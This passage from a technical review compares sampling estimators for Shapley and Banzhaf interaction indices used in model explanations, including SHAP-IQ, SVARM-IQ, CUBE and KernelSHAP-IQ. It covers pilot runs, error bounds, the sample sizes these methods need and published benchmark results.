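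For most explanations, an absolute tolerance in units of the model's output is more sensible than a relative one, which can require close to a million contexts for a negligible interaction.

### Estimating the spread with a pilot run

A pilot run is a small first sample, for example 100 contexts, used only to estimate τ². The variance s² of the sample's second differences then replaces τ² in the normal formula. In Game B, a pilot with s² = 0.30 would give 461 contexts for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, compared with the correct 425.

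The reliability of this calculation depends on how heavy the tails of the second differences are. Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling*, measure this with the modified kurtosis

κ = mean of (Y − θ)⁴ / τ⁴

which equals 3 for a normal distribution. For a pilot with m₀ contexts, the standard deviation of s², as a fraction of τ², is

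√{ [κ − (m₀ − 3)/(m₀ − 1)] / m₀ }

The required number of contexts is proportional to s², so it has the same relative error as s². With 100 pilot contexts, the error is 1.4% in Game A, where κ is 1, and 14% in Game B, where κ is 2.9. A pilot of this size is good enough for both games.

It can fail badly when a few rare contexts contribute most of the variance. For example, a pair's second difference might be 2 when three particular players are present and three others are absent, and 0 otherwise. A text classifier could behave this way if its score jumped from −1 to 1 only for a complete phrase, and only without certain qualifying words. In a random order of the six players and j, the three required players come before j and the other three after it with probability 3! · 3!/7! = 1/140.

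The interaction is 2/140, or 0.014, and the variance is 0.028. Estimating it to within 0.01 at 95% takes about 1,090 contexts. In a pilot of 100 contexts, three outcomes are possible:

- With probability 49%, the pilot contains none of the rare contexts. Then s² is 0, the formula asks for no further samples, and the estimate is 0.
- With probability 35%, it contains exactly one, and the formula asks for about 1,540 contexts.
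- With probability 16%, it contains two or more, and the formula asks for at least 3,000.

The calculated number of samples is either zero or too high. A pilot needs 418 contexts to have a 95% chance of including at least one rare context.

*When and How to Pilot* (2026) gives a general analysis of this problem for two-stage experiments. If an unusual value has probability p, a pilot of size m₀ misses it with probability (1 − p)^m₀, and the outcome then looks constant. If the unusual value can be arbitrarily large, so can the true variance, and no finite upper limit calculated from such a pilot is safe, whatever the pilot's size. When a model's output is bounded, the variance of its second differences is bounded too, so r²/4 can still serve as a fallback. If all second differences in a pilot are equal, the interaction may still vary, so the next step should be a larger pilot or the range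 formula.

Hickernell and colleagues reduce the risk differently, by multiplying the pilot's standard deviation by a safety factor greater than 1. The user supplies an upper limit on κ, and their inequality gives the pilot size at which the inflated value is unlikely to be too small. With a safety factor of 1.5 and a 97.5% guarantee, the pilot needs 236 contexts for Game B. For the pair with rare contexts, κ is 138 and the pilot needs about 17,300, far more than the estimate itself needs. The guarantee holds only if the user's limit on κ is correct, which the pilot cannot confirm. The safety factor also multiplies the number of samples in the main run by 1.5², or 2.25.

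The final average can include the pilot contexts or leave them out. *High-Confident Nonparametric Fixed-Width Uncertainty Intervals*, a statistics paper from 2019, includes them and draws only the remaining observations in the second stage. Its first sample has a fixed minimum size and is larger when the required precision is tighter. Keeping the pilot saves evaluations but can introduce a small bias, because the pilot's values then affect both the average and the number of contexts in it. In the example with rare contexts, the run stops early when the pilot contains no rare context, so the average over many runs is too low. Discarding the pilot removes this bias, provided the main run always has some minimum size.

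Gutiérrez and colleagues' more elaborate algorithm samples each context size separately. It uses half of all samples as a pilot to estimate the variances, then distributes the rest according to those estimates. Repeatedly checking the error during the run to decide when to stop is a different method and needs its own safeguards.

### The objection to central-limit intervals

Maleki and colleagues object to using the normal approximation at all. They were responding to Castro and colleagues, who based the error bound for their Shapley value sampling method on the central limit theorem. The theorem describes the limit as the number of samples goes to infinity, but with a finite number, the distribution of the average differs from a normal one by an amount that depends on the unknown distribution of the marginal contributions. Maleki and colleagues call this error unquantifiable and conclude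 that a bound ignoring it is inaccurate. *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) makes the same criticism of central-limit intervals and constructs guaranteed intervals for variables that take only the values 0 and 1, as the second difference in Game A does.

The objection applies equally to the sample-size formula of Gutiérrez and colleagues and to the central-limit confidence interval for a Shapley interaction effect in *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (2024). The Chebyshev and Hoeffding formulas avoid it because they hold for every finite number of samples. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove one bound of each type for their own estimator, for interactions of any order.

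How much the neglected error matters can be calculated if something is known about the distribution. The Berry–Esseen inequality, in the version that Hickernell and colleagues use, limits the difference between the true distribution function of the standardized average and the normal one to

0.3328 · (M₃ + 0.429) / √m

where M₃ is the mean of |Y − θ|³ divided by τ³. Maleki and colleagues mention this inequality but reject it because it needs strong assumptions. In Game A, M₃ is 1, and the limit is 0.024 with 384 contexts. An interval has two ends, so its nominal 95% coverage is guaranteed to be at least 90%. About 630 contexts would guarantee the full 95%, somewhat fewer than Hoeffding's 738. The actual coverage with 384 contexts, calculated from the binomial distribution, is already about 95%.

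The normal approximation also works for the pair with rare contexts if the sample size is right. With 1,090 contexts, the estimate falls within 0.01 of the exact interaction about 95% of the time. The problem in that example is the pilot's estimate of the variance, which would affect Chebyshev's formula just as much because its guarantee assumes that the variance is known. Maleki and colleagues are right that the central limit theorem gives no guarantee for a finite sample. But of their two alternatives, only Hoeffding's inequality avoids relying on a pilot estimate, and only if the range follows from the limits of the output.

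When the range r of the marginal contributions is much larger than the Shapley value, Maleki and colleagues also derive an error bound that grows with √r instead of r. This bound contains unspecified constants, so it does not give a specific number of samples.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to Shapley values that rank the uncertain inputs of a system, assuming that the sampled marginal contributions are independent and using one common range for all of them. For interactions, independence holds when each context is a fresh random draw and the value function is deterministic. It fails if, for example, the sampler pairs each context with its complement, or if all evaluations share one random draw of background data. The formulas above do not apply as they stand in such cases.

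### Precision for all pairs at once

All numbers so far refer to one pair chosen in advance. An explanation usually reports every pair, and a 5% failure probability for each of 190 pairs allows an average of 9.5 pairs per explanation to miss the tolerance. That may be acceptable for an overview, but not if readers will rely on whichever pair stands out.

To have a 95% chance that every pair is within the tolerance, one can divide the failure probability among the pairs. The probability that at least one of M estimates fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. It is therefore enough to give each pair a failure probability of δ/M:

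m ≥ ln(2M/δ) · r² / (2ε²)

The union bound does not require the errors of different pairs to be independent, so it remains valid when the pairs share coalitions.

With 20 players, M is 190. For a range of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the requirement rises from 738 to 1,788 contexts per pair. The increase is moderate because M appears only inside a logarithm. Chebyshev's formula has δ in the denominator, so it would require 190 times as many contexts as before, or 380,000 per pair for a variance of 0.25.

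If one samples each pair separately, with four evaluations per context, the total cost is high:

| Players | Pairs | Contexts per pair | Evaluations, pairs sampled separately | Evaluations, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91 | 1,640 | 596,960 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,788 | 1,358,880 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,953 | 3,398,220 | about 1.07 billion |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,160 | 10,584,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

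For 20 players, the sampled explanation would need 30% more model evaluations than the exact one and would still contain errors. Under these assumptions, separate sampling needs fewer evaluations than enumeration with 21 or more players. With the range of 4 that follows from a probability output, every evaluation count for sampling in the table would be about 16 times as high, and separate sampling would need fewer evaluations than enumeration only with 26 or more players.

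The normal approximation saves few evaluations here. Dividing the 5% error probability among 190 pairs raises z from 1.96 to 3.65. With a variance of 0.25, each pair then requires about 1,330 contexts, for a total of roughly 1.01 million evaluations, just below the number needed for the exact calculation.

Two changes can reduce these totals substantially. The first is to run a pilot and then use most of the evaluations on pairs with a large spread, because the others need fewer contexts. *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* proposes an adaptive allocation for this reason. The second, which reduces the totals more, is to use each evaluation for many pairs at once instead of for a single second difference.

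## Choosing an estimator that averages sampled coalitions

Estimators that average sampled coalition values differ mainly in how many interactions they update with each model evaluation. The comparisons below use 20 players (190 pairs) and 384 contexts per pair, the number Game A needs for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence.

### Separate contexts and random permutations

Sampling contexts separately for each pair takes four evaluations per context and updates only that pair, so 384 contexts for each of 190 pairs take about 292,000 evaluations. The method is good when only a few pairs matter, because five pairs need only 7,680 evaluations.

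Permutation sampling, which Gutiérrez and colleagues used in their tests, shares some evaluations between pairs:

1. Draw a random ordering of all players.
2. Starting from the empty coalition, add the players one at a time and evaluate the model after each addition. This takes n + 1 evaluations.
3. For every two neighbours in the ordering, treat the players before them as the context. Step 2 has already supplied three of the four values in the second difference. The missing one is the context plus the later neighbour, which adds n − 1 evaluations over the whole ordering.

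One ordering of 20 players takes 2n = 40 evaluations and gives 19 second differences, or about 2.1 evaluations per second difference instead of four.

A permutation only updates pairs whose members are adjacent. It has n − 1 adjacent pairs out of n(n − 1)/2, so any given pair is adjacent with probability 2/n, or 1/10 with 20 players. Collecting an average of 384 observations per pair then takes 3,840 permutations and about 154,000 evaluations, roughly half as many as sampling each pair separately would take. The number of observations varies by pair, from about 330 to about 440.

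Fumagalli and colleagues write the Shapley interaction index as an average over all permutations, counting a permutation as zero if the group's members are not adjacent in it. Taken literally, that average equals the index multiplied by the probability that the members are adjacent. To compute the index itself, a program has to average only over the permutations in which they are adjacent.

For triples, the probability that all three players are adjacent in a permutation falls to 6/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 63 with 20 players. Collecting 384 observations per triple therefore takes about 24,300 permutations of 76 evaluations each. That is 1.85 million evaluations, more than the 1.05 million needed to enumerate all coalitions.

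### SHAP-IQ: one evaluation for every interaction

SHAP-IQ, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues introduced, avoids second differences altogether. It relies on the fact that every coalition T occurs exactly once in the formula for the interaction of a group K. The members of K in T form one part of the coalition, and the remaining players in T form the context. The index is therefore a weighted sum over all coalitions:

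I(K) = Σ v(T) · γ(T, K)

γ(T, K) = (−1)^(s − |T ∩ K|) / [(n − s + 1) · C(n − s, |T| − |T ∩ K|)]

For a pair, the weight γ is positive if T contains both players or neither, and negative if it contains exactly one. Because v(T) does not depend on K, one evaluation can update the estimate for every pair and every triple, with a different weight for each.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Evaluate all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes, and add up their weighted values to get an exact part c(K) for every group.
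2. Draw B coalitions of the other sizes at random, where q(T) is the probability of drawing T.
3. After each evaluation, add the reweighted value to the running average of every group.

The estimate is

Î(K) = c(K) + (1/B) · Σ [v(T) − v(∅)] · γ(T, K) / q(T)

with the sum over the B sampled coalitions. In step 1, the algorithm enumerates a size if the expected number of draws is at least one for each coalition of that size. Very small and very large coalitions are few in number, so random draws would mostly repeat them.

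The estimator is unbiased because the division by q(T) cancels the probability of drawing T. On average, each coalition contributes its exact term in the sum. Let σ²(K) be the variance of one reweighted value. With independent draws, the sampling variance is σ²(K)/B, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(|Î(K) − I(K)| > ε) ≤ σ²(K) / (B · ε²)

The variance of the reweighted values within a run estimates σ²(K), so a single run gives a standard error for every interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues update this estimate after each evaluation with Welford's algorithm, a standard formula for running variances. Chebyshev's inequality no longer gives a strict guarantee when it uses the estimated variance because, as in a pilot run, the sample may miss rare extreme values.

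The errors of different pairs within a run are not independent. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pair estimates have the same sum in every run if the algorithm evaluates all coalitions of sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n exactly. The errors of the 190 pairs therefore add up to zero, so if some pairs are overestimated, others must be underestimated.

### The price of reuse

A second difference subtracts coalition values from each other, so a constant added to v cancels within each difference. SHAP-IQ instead sums whole coalition values with positive and negative weights, so the constant cancels only on average over many coalitions.

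Suppose the algorithm draws each coalition's size from 0 to 20 with equal probability. A sampled coalition of ten players then contributes 4.67 times its value to a pair's estimate if it contains both players or neither, and −4.2 times its value if it contains only one. If the model returns about 0.8 for every non-empty coalition and 0 for the empty one, each of these contributions is about 3.7 or −3.4, even though almost no players interact. Multipliers can be much larger at extreme sizes. The coalition that contains only the pair has a multiplier of 210 and appears on average once in 3,990 draws.

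The table compares standard errors in Game A with 20 players when 10,000 evaluations have to cover all 190 pairs. Inactive players are the 17 who never affect the value. The last column shows SVARM-IQ, an estimator that the next subsection describes. To simplify the comparison, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ sample every coalition size with equal probability here.

| Pair | Exact interaction | Separate contexts | Permutations | SHAP-IQ | SVARM-IQ |
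|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players i and j | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Player i and an inactive player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two inactive players | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

SHAP-IQ is much more precise for the pair that interacts, but it adds noise to the estimates for pairs whose second difference is zero in every context. Evaluating every coalition of size 0 to 2 and 18 to 20 takes 422 of the 10,000 evaluations and lowers the standard error for two inactive players from 0.05 to 0.02, because the coalitions with the largest multipliers are no longer chosen at random.

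Thies and colleagues analyse this effect for general games. They call the method maximum sample reuse and derive its exact variance for independent draws, with every size sampled and without subtracting v(∅):

sampling variance = (1/B) · [Σ v(T)² · γ(T, K)² / q(T) − I(K)²]

The sum contains the square of v(T), so the variance depends on the level of the model's output as well as on its changes. Their theorem covers coalitions drawn with equal probability for each size. Let V be the largest absolute value of v. For the Shapley interaction index, the variance is then at most

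- a constant times V² · log n / B for single players (order 1)
- a constant times V² · n^(s − 1) / B for groups of order s ≥ 2

The constants depend only on the order. Thies and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds. Some games reach these rates, so nobody can improve the theorem's dependence on n. Their example is the game in which every coalition has value 1. All its interactions are zero, but the estimator has the largest variance possible for values between −1 and 1.

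The rates omit the constants, but one can calculate the worst case for 20 players from the proof's exact expression for the sum. The variance factor in the table is the sampling variance multiplied by B when V is 1.

| Order | Variance factor | Standard error with 10,000 coalitions | Coalitions for an error of 0.05 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single players) | 7.6 | 0.03 | 11,600 |
| 2 (pairs) | 57.7 | 0.08 | 88,600 |
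| 3 (triples) | 395 | 0.20 | 608,000 |

Moving from pairs to triples multiplies the required number of coalitions by 6.9. The rate n^(s − 1) alone would give a factor of 20, but the constant is smaller for triples. In the worst case, triples need more than half of the 1.05 million coalitions in the full enumeration. These numbers apply to the precision of each interaction separately, although one sample covers all of them.

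SHAP-IQ subtracts v(∅) from every value, so it estimates a constant game without error. The subtraction helps little if the output with no players is far from its typical level. For example, a game that is 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for all others still has a variance factor of 57.6 for pairs. Subtracting any other constant instead, such as the average output in a separate pilot sample, does not bias the interactions.

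The growth also depends on the index. For the Banzhaf interaction index, Thies and colleagues find a variance factor proportional to 4^s · √n, which quadruples with each additional order. With 20 players, the factor is 42 for pairs and 168 for triples.

Part of the variance comes from all groups sharing one sampling distribution. Drawing coalitions in proportion to one group's weights keeps the factor to at most 4^s (16 for a pair, 64 for a triple) regardless of the number of players, but that distribution suits only that group.

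Reuse is still worthwhile for most pairs whose second differences vary noticeably. Let τ² again be the variance of a pair's second differences. With 20 players and a total of B evaluations for all pairs, the sampling variance is 760τ²/B with separate contexts and about 400τ²/B with permutations. For SHAP-IQ it is at most 57.7/B if v lies between −1 and 1, so SHAP-IQ is certain to be more precise than permutation sampling for any pair with τ above 0.38. Below that, which of the two is more precise depends on the game.

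Experiments by Thies and colleagues are consistent with the theorem. They used the method to correct the errors of a fitted surrogate model on 32 tabular data sets. For pairs, the correction reduced the error as the budget increased, but the benefit shrank with more players. At higher orders, the correction sometimes increased the error, even in medium-sized games with large budgets.

### SVARM-IQ: averaging within strata

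SVARM-IQ, by Kolpaczki and colleagues, also updates every interaction with each evaluation, but it prevents most of the noise that comes from the level of v. It does this by stratification, which divides a population into similar groups, called strata, and averages within each one.

For a group K, a stratum consists of all coalitions that contain the same subset W of K and the same number ℓ of other players. Let A(W, ℓ) be the average of v over that stratum. The Shapley interaction index is

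I(K) = Σ (−1)^(s − |W|) · A(W, ℓ) / (n − s + 1)

where the sum runs over all subsets W of K and all context sizes ℓ from 0 to n − s. A pair has four strata for each context size, or 76 with 20 players.

The update rule is simple. After evaluating a coalition T, the algorithm finds for every group K the subset W = T ∩ K and the number ℓ = |T| − |W|. It then includes v(T) in the average of that stratum:

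new average = old average + [v(T) − old average] / number of samples in the stratum

For instance, a coalition of ten players that contains i but not j updates the stratum "i present, j absent, nine others" of the pair (i, j), and one stratum of each of the other 189 pairs. At the end, the algorithm combines the averages with the formula above. It can calculate several orders and indices from the same sample.

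If v is constant, every stratum average in SVARM-IQ equals that constant, so the positive and negative terms cancel exactly. A run of SHAP-IQ may draw more coalitions with positive weights than with negative ones, which causes an error that grows with the level of v. SVARM-IQ avoids this error because each stratum has a fixed weight however many samples it receives. Its sampling variance comes only from differences in v between coalitions in the same stratum.

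Like SHAP-IQ, the algorithm by Kolpaczki and colleagues evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes. With 20 players and equal probabilities for all sizes, sizes 0, 1, 19 and 20 take 42 evaluations. The algorithm also evaluates every coalition of sizes 2 and 18 when the budget reaches about 3,300, and of sizes 3 and 17 at about 17,500. With a budget of 2^n, it evaluates every coalition and its result is exact.

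For the Shapley interaction index of a pair, the error bound is

mean squared error ≤ (2/B) · Σ σ²(W, ℓ)

where B is the number of evaluations left for random sampling, σ²(W, ℓ) is the variance of v within a stratum, and the sum includes only the strata that the algorithm samples. With 20 players and exact treatment of sizes 0, 1, 19 and 20, there are 68 such strata. If v has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, 10,000 sampled coalitions give a standard error of at most 0.012.

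For triples and larger groups, the factor 2 in the bound becomes n^(s − 1), which is 400 for a triple with 20 players. Part of this increase comes from the proof. For pairs, Kolpaczki and colleagues used a more careful argument, with a sampling distribution that favours small and large coalitions, which made the bound n/2 times smaller than the general one. They expected similar improvements to be possible for orders 3 and 4 but kept the simpler proof.

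The bounds and the proof of unbiasedness assume that every stratum contains at least one sample. To ensure this, Kolpaczki and colleagues begin the theoretical version with a warm-up phase that evaluates one coalition for each sampled stratum of each group. With 20 players, the warm-up takes 12,920 evaluations for the pairs alone. The practical version omits the warm-up and starts every stratum average at 0, so a stratum with no samples keeps an average of 0 in the estimate.

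The resulting bias can matter at small budgets. With 20 players and a budget of 2,000, a run has a 55% chance of never drawing the coalition of everyone except i and j. If that coalition has a value of 0.9, the estimate for the pair is too low by 0.9/19, or 0.047. A budget above 3,300 removes this error because the algorithm then enumerates all coalitions of 18 players. With 5,000 evaluations, each of the strata hardest to reach at random has a less than 1% chance of being empty.

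### Benchmark comparisons

Fumagalli and colleagues compared SHAP-IQ with permutation sampling on 50 film reviews and 50 photographs, each with 14 players. They used up to 16,384 evaluations and measured errors against exact interactions. SHAP-IQ had a lower mean squared error on the reviews for orders 1 to 3, and on both tasks it identified more of the ten strongest pairs and triples. Fourteen players have 16,384 coalitions in total, so only the results at smaller budgets help in choosing a sampling method.

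Their test with 30 players is closer to cases where sampling is necessary. It used 50 synthetic games, each the sum of 50 unanimity terms with random positive coefficients, and the largest budget covered 0.0015% of all coalitions. SHAP-IQ had the lowest error for pairs on every index tested. For the faithful Shapley index, it outperformed the regression method, which had been more accurate on the film reviews. But these synthetic games may differ considerably from the output of a trained model.

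In one test on the film reviews, Fumagalli and colleagues ran SHAP-IQ without random sampling, using only the exact part c(K). For plots that split each interaction among its players, this biased estimator was more accurate than the complete, unbiased one. It has no sampling variance, and its bias was smaller than the complete estimator's sampling error.

Kolpaczki and colleagues tested SVARM-IQ on film reviews with 14 players and on photographs divided into 16 patches and classified by a vision transformer. For pairs and triples, SVARM-IQ had a lower mean squared error than both SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling, and its error fell particularly fast at small budgets. For one photograph, they ran SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling with 5,000 evaluations, 7.6% of the 65,536 needed for exact values. In a plot of single-patch and pair values, the SVARM-IQ estimates were almost indistinguishable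 from the exact values, while permutation sampling produced visible errors.

Largely the same researchers developed SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, and all the tests on trained models used at most 16 players. Within that range, the evidence favours SVARM-IQ for estimating all pairs at once. SVARM-IQ also depends less on the level of v, which is a reason to expect the same for larger inputs if the budget is large enough to fill the strata. But SHAP-IQ gives a standard error from a single run. Separate contexts are still preferable for a handful of chosen pairs.

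### CUBE: balanced coalitions instead of random ones

In random sampling, chance determines how often each combination of players appears. Experimental designs in agriculture and industry use a balanced set of combinations instead. Kim, Choi and colleagues apply this idea to pair interactions in the 2026 version of *CUBE*. Their method estimates the Banzhaf interaction index. They have not extended it to the Shapley interaction index, which weights contexts unequally.

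A CUBE run starts by giving each player a different random label of r bits, where 2^r must exceed the number of players. It then forms one coalition from each of the 2^r strings of r bits. A player is in the coalition if its label and the string both have a one in an even number of positions. The run reverses this rule for a random set of players, half of them on average. Finally, it adds the complement of each coalition, which contains all the players not in it, so the budget B is 2 · 2^r. The smallest budget for 20 players is 64.

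In the resulting set of coalitions, any three players appear in all eight combinations of present and absent equally often. The estimate for a pair is

Î(i, j) = (4/B) · Σ ± v(T)

with a plus sign if T contains both players or neither, and a minus sign if it contains one. Every evaluation updates every pair, as in SHAP-IQ, but the balance cancels the level of v and all separate effects of single players exactly, in each run.

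The remaining errors come from other interactions. The design has far fewer coalitions than the full set, so two different combinations of players can have the same pattern of plus and minus signs in all of them. The estimate then includes the other combination's effect, a problem that statisticians call aliasing. Kim and colleagues calculate the probability of each such coincidence, which is highest when the two combinations differ by four players:

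P(coincidence) = 2 / (B − 6)

This is 1/29 for a budget of 64. The random reversals give the error a positive or negative sign with equal probability, so the estimator is unbiased.

With 20 players and only 64 evaluations, CUBE returns exactly 0.5 for the pair (i, j) in every run of Game A, and exactly 0.1 in Game B. Random sampling of 16 contexts also takes 64 evaluations, but has standard errors of 0.13 and 0.16 under the Banzhaf weights. However, in Game A, CUBE also assigns a false interaction of 0.5 or −0.5 to any given pair of inactive players with probability 3/29. An average run contains about 16 of these among the 190 pairs, each as strong as the three real interactions. With 1,024 evaluations, the average falls to 0.9.

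A practical remedy is to divide the budget among several independent designs and average their estimates. Averaging 16 designs of 64 evaluations gives a worst-case variance only 10% higher than one design of 1,024, and it shrinks a false interaction that occurs in one design from 0.5 to 0.03. The spread of the 16 estimates also provides a standard error.

Kim and colleagues show with synthetic 12-player functions that estimates with the same mean squared error can differ in how often they have the wrong sign. For a budget of 64, they constructed two functions in which the same pair has the same positive interaction and its estimate has the same mean squared error. One function contains a single strong competing interaction, and CUBE's estimate for the pair has the wrong sign in 1 of 58 runs on average. The other spreads the competing effects over 45 weak interactions, and the sign is always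 correct.

They also compared estimators on three tabular data sets, using a tree ensemble and a neural network for each. All methods estimated Banzhaf interactions with equal budgets. They measured error as the mean squared error over all pairs, divided by the variance of the model's output.

| Data set | Players | Budgets | Coalitions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 32 to 128 | 256 |
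| White Wine Quality | 11 | 32 to 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Adult (income prediction) | 14 | 32 to 1,024 | 16,384 |

CUBE generally had lower errors than SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and a simpler method that pairs random coalitions with their complements. These results support balanced designs for small budgets, at least for Banzhaf interactions in tabular models. All three data sets are small enough to enumerate, so the advantage is untested on larger inputs.

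CUBE was not the most accurate method overall. A surrogate model built from decision trees had lower errors than CUBE at several small budgets. At the largest budget for each data set, a regression that fits all single and pair effects jointly had the lowest average error for both types of model.

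## Choosing an estimator that fits a regression or surrogate model

The two methods that outperformed CUBE at some budgets, a regression and a tree surrogate, fit a simpler function to the sampled coalition values and then calculate that function's interactions. Their sampling variance comes from the part of v that the simpler function cannot reproduce, so a close fit can give precise estimates from few evaluations.

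### KernelSHAP and weighted least squares

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by fitting an additive function

u(S) = v(∅) + Σ β(i)

where the sum runs over the players in S. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out, the coefficients β(i) minimize

Σ μ(S) · [u(S) − v(S)]²

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

The sum covers every coalition except the empty one and the full set N, and the coefficients must add up to v(N) − v(∅). With these weights, the best coefficients are the Shapley values, even when the model fits poorly. In Game A with three players, all three Shapley values are 1/3, so u predicts 2/3 for every pair of players, although the true value is 0.

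KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to μ(S) and solves the same problem on the sample. With 20 players, the 40 coalitions of sizes 1 and 19 receive about 30% of the draws. If the model is additive, any sample that determines the coefficients gives a perfect fit, so the estimates have no sampling variance.

### The biased and unbiased versions

KernelSHAP computes two averages over the sampled coalitions, a matrix that records how often each pair of players occurs together and a vector that depends on the coalition values. It then multiplies the inverse of the matrix by the vector. The mean of such a product generally differs from the product of the means, so the formula doesn't show whether KernelSHAP is unbiased, although its estimates converge to the exact values.

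Covert and Lee constructed an unbiased version by replacing the sampled matrix with its exact expectation, which does not depend on the model. SHAP-IQ extends this version to interactions. When a sample happens to contain one player unusually often, the sampled matrix and the vector both shift, and in the original version these shifts largely cancel. In the unbiased version only the vector shifts, so the estimates are noisy even for an additive model.

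*Improving KernelSHAP* measured how much variance the unbiased version adds. On a data set of census incomes, with 256 samples per run, the average variance was 0.0208 for the unbiased version and 0.0007 for the original. The original's squared bias was 0.0000 to four decimals. The unbiased version's measured squared bias was 0.0002, but this came from sampling noise, because the mean of 100 runs still has a variance of 0.0208/100, or 0.0002. On the German credit data, the same calculation gives 0.2561/100, or 0.0026, which also matches the measured squared bias. Comparing the mean of R runs with the exact value therefore cannot detect a squared bias much smaller than the variance divided by R.

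The table shows how many samples each version needs to reach the same mean squared error, relative to the fastest version. In the last two columns of results, both versions use pairing, which means they evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement.

| Data set | Unbiased | Original | Unbiased, paired | Original, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 381 | 12.7 | 129 | 1 |
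| Bank marketing | 176 | 7.4 | 91 | 1 |
| German credit | 17,437 | 13.7 | 422 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 90 | 2.5 | 40 | 1 |

For Shapley values, the original version is clearly the better choice despite its possible bias. This may not hold for interactions, because a regression on pairs has far more coefficients to estimate. The Shapley value regressions have one coefficient per player, so 256 samples were many times the number of coefficients in the income, bank and credit data.

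### KernelSHAP-IQ

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, extend the method to the Shapley interaction index. Their estimator works through the orders one at a time, using the same sampled coalitions throughout. For pairs, it has three steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley values φ(i) with KernelSHAP.
2. For each sampled coalition T, calculate the residual y(T) = v(T) − v(∅) − Σ φ(i), with the sum over the players in T.
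3. Fit the residuals with the function −½ Σ I(i, j), where the sum runs over all pairs that T splits, meaning that one member is in T and the other is not.

The factor of −½ corrects an error in the additive function. Suppose two players produce a value of 1 together and nothing separately. Each has a Shapley value of ½, so the additive function predicts ½ when only one of them is present. Their interaction is 1, and subtracting half of it gives the correct value of 0.

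In the third step, each coalition T of size 2 to n − 2 has weight 1/C(n − 4, |T| − 2), and all other coalitions have a very large weight. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that, with four or more players and all coalitions included, the solution converges to the exact pair interactions as the large weight goes to infinity. For triples and larger groups, they confirmed a similar formula numerically but could not prove it.

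A simpler variant fits all interaction orders at once with KernelSHAP's weights. In tests, its estimates were often good at small budgets, particularly in games with many players, so it can be preferable for a short run despite its bias. It is the wrong choice for a long run because it does not converge to the Shapley interaction index.

On tabular data about bike rentals and house prices, both variants of KernelSHAP-IQ were more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. On 14-word film reviews, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were the best methods for pairs, and KernelSHAP-IQ was better for triples. The tests on trained models had at most 16 players. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that errors in lower-order estimates carry over to higher orders, because each step fits the residuals of the previous one.

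### The floor on the budget

Each evaluation gives a regression one equation. With 20 players, a regression on all single players and pairs has 211 coefficients (a constant, 20 single effects and 190 pair effects). Adding the 1,140 triples raises the total to 1,351. If the sample contains fewer distinct coalitions than the regression has coefficients, infinitely many functions fit the sample equally well.

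Software may still return an answer in this situation, usually the solution with the smallest coefficients. If every player is present with probability ½, that solution keeps on average only B/211 of each coefficient, where B is the number of distinct coalitions. With 105 evaluations, the estimated interactions would therefore be about half as large as they should be.

Just above the floor, the solution is unique but very unstable, because the regression has almost no surplus equations with which to average out the misfit. For p coefficients and normally distributed regression inputs, a standard result makes the sampling variance proportional to

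1 / (B − p − 1)

The inputs here are zeros and ones, so the formula is only a rough guide. The table applies it to the pair (i, j) in Game A with 20 players. Every player is present with probability ½, so the methods estimate the Banzhaf interaction, which for this pair is also 0.5. The averaging column shows the standard error of an estimator that reweights and adds up the coalition values, as SHAP-IQ does.

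| Evaluations | Standard error, regression | Standard error, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 420 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

The regression is worse than averaging at 220 evaluations but about 2.5 times as precise at 10,000. Its standard error falls by a factor of about 5 between 220 and 440 evaluations, whereas the square-root law predicts a factor of 1.4. Extrapolating from a pilot run just above the minimum number of evaluations therefore greatly overstates the standard error of a longer run. With five times as many evaluations as coefficients, the standard error is within about 12% of the square-root law's prediction.

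For 20 players, this means roughly 1,000 evaluations for all pairs and about 6,800 for all triples, far fewer than the 1.05 million coalitions in the full enumeration. With 72 players, there are 2,556 pairs, and the same rule requires about 13,000 evaluations.

### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates each randomly drawn coalition T and its complement N \ T, so a budget of B evaluations covers B/2 random draws. In the four data sets above, pairing cut the number of evaluations the original KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 13.7.

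The explanation starts from a split of the value function into two parts:

even part: e(T) = [v(T) + v(N \ T)] / 2

odd part: o(T) = [v(T) − v(N \ T)] / 2

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and that pairing removes the even part from KernelSHAP's regression. Its estimator, OddSHAP, fits interactions only within the odd part. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that paired KernelSHAP returns the same Shapley values as a regression that also fits every pair effect on the same coalitions. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that paired KernelSHAP is exact for models without interactions beyond pairs.

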